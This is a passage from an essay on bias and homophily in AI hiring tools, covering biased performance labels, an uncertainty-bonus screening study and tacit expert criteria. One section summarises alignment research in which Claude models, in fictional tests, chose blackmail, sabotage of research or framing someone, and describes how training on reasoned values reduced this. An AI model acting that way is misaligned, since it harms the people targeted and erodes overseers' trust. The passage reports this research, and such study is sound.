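A hiring firm would naturally use job performance as the outcome, but it can observe performance only for people it hired. Suppose the two groups of applicants are equally able, but all the interviewers come from A and add 0.25 to the ratings of candidates from A, as in the earlier example of a taste. The hires from A have an average ability of 1.28 and the hires from B an average of 1.49, because candidates from B had to meet a higher standard. A model trained on the hires' performance would learn to mark applicants from A down by about 0.2 points, which is wrong for the applicants it will judge. If the interviewers had no such taste but judged people from A more accurately, the hires from A would average 1.61 and the model would learn to favour A, which is also wrong.

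Supervisors can be biased too. If the supervisors in the first case also come from A and add the same 0.25 when they rate people like themselves, the average rating of hires from A rises to 1.53, close to the 1.49 for hires from B. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the interviewers had held both groups to the same standard, because the supervisors' favouritism hides the interviewers'.

### Interviewing people the firm knows little about

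In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) address the problem of missing outcomes by changing whom the firm interviews. They studied 88,666 applications submitted between January 2016 and April 2019 for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on an online form, without meeting them, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

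Some developers of screening software train it to predict the recruiter's decision, and others count everyone the firm never interviewed as a failure. Li and colleagues rejected both methods because they confuse a recruiter's decision with whether it was right. They trained their models only on interviewed applicants, to predict whether the company would hire a person if it interviewed her and whether she would accept. An ordinary model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance. Their alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty:

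score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger the further an applicant's file is from the average file, especially on features that vary little among the people in the model's training data. It shrinks as more people like her are added to that data. This rule is close to homophily in reverse, because it adds points for distance from the people the company already knows, whereas the evaluators in the ideal point formula took points off for distance from themselves. The company does this to learn, since interviewing an unfamiliar kind of applicant produces an outcome it would otherwise never observe.

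Li and colleagues applied both models to the applications from 2018 and 2019, letting each pick as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with the uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Training on outcomes thus didn't lead the ordinary model to select more people from unfamiliar groups. The model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. These groups made up about 13% of applicants, and the bonus raised their share of interviewees well above that, with little reduction in the estimated hiring rate.

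The two estimates call for caution because neither model was used to select applicants. Many of the people the models would have selected were never interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred how they would have done from interviewed applicants with similar files. This is reasonable if the recruiters knew little that the data leave out, and they did work from largely the same form. A separate check relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, the company hired 8.5% of those scored above the median by the model with the bonus and 6.3% of those scored below it. This difference is in the same direction as the main result, but the standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so it could be due to chance.

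When Li and colleagues withheld race, ethnicity and sex from the model with the bonus, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian had made an applicant look familiar to the model. Without that information, many Asian applicants looked unusual because of their schools and earlier jobs, so their bonuses grew.

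For a firm that wants to remove homophily, the method's main weakness is that it predicts who gets hired. At this company, applicants who do well in the initial interview meet the employees they would work with, and the hiring team then grades them on technical skill, communication and cultural fit. The model is therefore predicting, in part, who will be judged a good fit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' discretion shapes their measure, and say that their results show improvement by the firm's own revealed standards. If Hallam's firm adopted the method, it would interview a wider range of people and predict more accurately which of them Hallam would prefer.

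Job performance would be a better target, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among the 180 hires whose ratings Li and colleagues could analyse, those recruiters would have most wanted to interview were less likely to get the top rating. The sample is small and far from random, and supervisors gave the ratings.

### Written criteria with reasons

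The firm could instead write down the criteria its people endorse and stop inferring them from choices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done something similar for its AI's character and values. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that it uses to train Claude. The document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some matters where the stakes are especially high.

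Explaining why a criterion should not count helps a system handle cases that the instructions don't list. If the firm's document said only that rowing must not count, a system that followed it could go on favouring sailors. If it said that pastimes should not count because they mostly reflect what a family could afford and whom the interviewer would enjoy meeting, the same reasoning would cover sailing and skiing. The system could still give credit for persistence, whether the candidate had shown it through rowing or a night job.

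Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training on reasons with training on cases. Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it had a goal and an unethical option for reaching it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of trials. Further training on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI refusing such options lowered this only to 15%. Using Anthropic's own preference model to select the transcripts was even less effective, probably because that model was poor at judging behaviour in these situations. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

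All of those transcripts resembled the test. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These conversations contained less than a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of test-like cases but worked as well, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The most important step in preparing them was having a model rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%, so changing the setting alone achieved little. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

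Kutasov and colleagues worked on one company's models and don't fully understand why some of their methods succeed. A later account from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less encouraging. Lindsey warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often alter its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither work tested hiring or homophily, so neither shows whether a model that had learned why rowing should not count would also stop favouring sailors.

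A model can also learn what a document says without following it. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. A document establishes only the stated criteria of the system that learns from it. To find the criteria the system actually uses, the firm would still have to test the finished system on paired applications.

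### What experts cannot put into words

Developers learn from experts' choices because experts can't write down everything they know, which is a serious objection to removing whatever an evaluator failed to mention. A list of criteria drawn from Hallam's notes and score sheet would have lost Owen's question about the client, the one reason for her choice that she would defend. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against copying experts' behaviour, but they accept that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially, when the environment is fairly predictable and people have had plenty of practice in it.

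Interviewers don't meet those conditions very well, since they see few candidates and never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Li and colleagues have some evidence on a related group, the recruiters who read the forms. Applicants who got past a strict recruiter were no more likely to be hired than those who got past a lenient one. If the recruiters had a skill that the data failed to capture, the strict recruiters' picks should have been stronger. But these recruiters had only a form to read, and the interviewers who later judged their picks had preferences of their own, so we can infer little from this finding about what a partner can learn from 45 minutes of conversation.

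A criterion can be unstated without being disavowed. Radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, according to studies that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. A radiologist may be unable to explain how she recognises a faint tumour, but she would reject tiredness as a reason for a diagnosis. A developer who recorded how long she had been working could estimate the effect of tiredness and remove it, without needing her to explain the rest of her skill. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no medical system that does this, and most don't collect the hours. Hallam's firm could treat rowing the same way, removing what she rejected after seeing the evidence and keeping the other things that influence her, including those she has never mentioned.

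This answer can lead the firm to choose worse consultants, because a disavowed criterion can still carry information. Suppose rowers are better consultants by 0.3 points on average, perhaps because they are used to getting up early and working when tired. If the firm chooses at random between a rower and an otherwise equal non-rower, it loses an average of 0.15 points per choice. It might recover some of that by measuring stamina directly. Hallam may have rejected rowing only because she assumed it was irrelevant, in which case reliable figures might change her mind. Priya's objection to fit doesn't depend on such figures, so a firm that agreed with her would have to accept the loss.

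The distinction also doesn't help with influences that nobody can name. Even after a search like Movva and colleagues', much of what a model learns from the choices may have no description, and an interviewer can neither endorse nor disavow that part. The firm has to keep or drop all of it, including any information about skill and any homophily. A swap test can reduce the uncertainty somewhat. If interviewers who rowed and interviewers who didn't reward the same unnamed qualities equally, a liking for fellow rowers probably isn't the reason. But the test can't detect a preference that every interviewer shares, such as one for the partners' brisk, easy tone at a firm that has never hired anyone without it.
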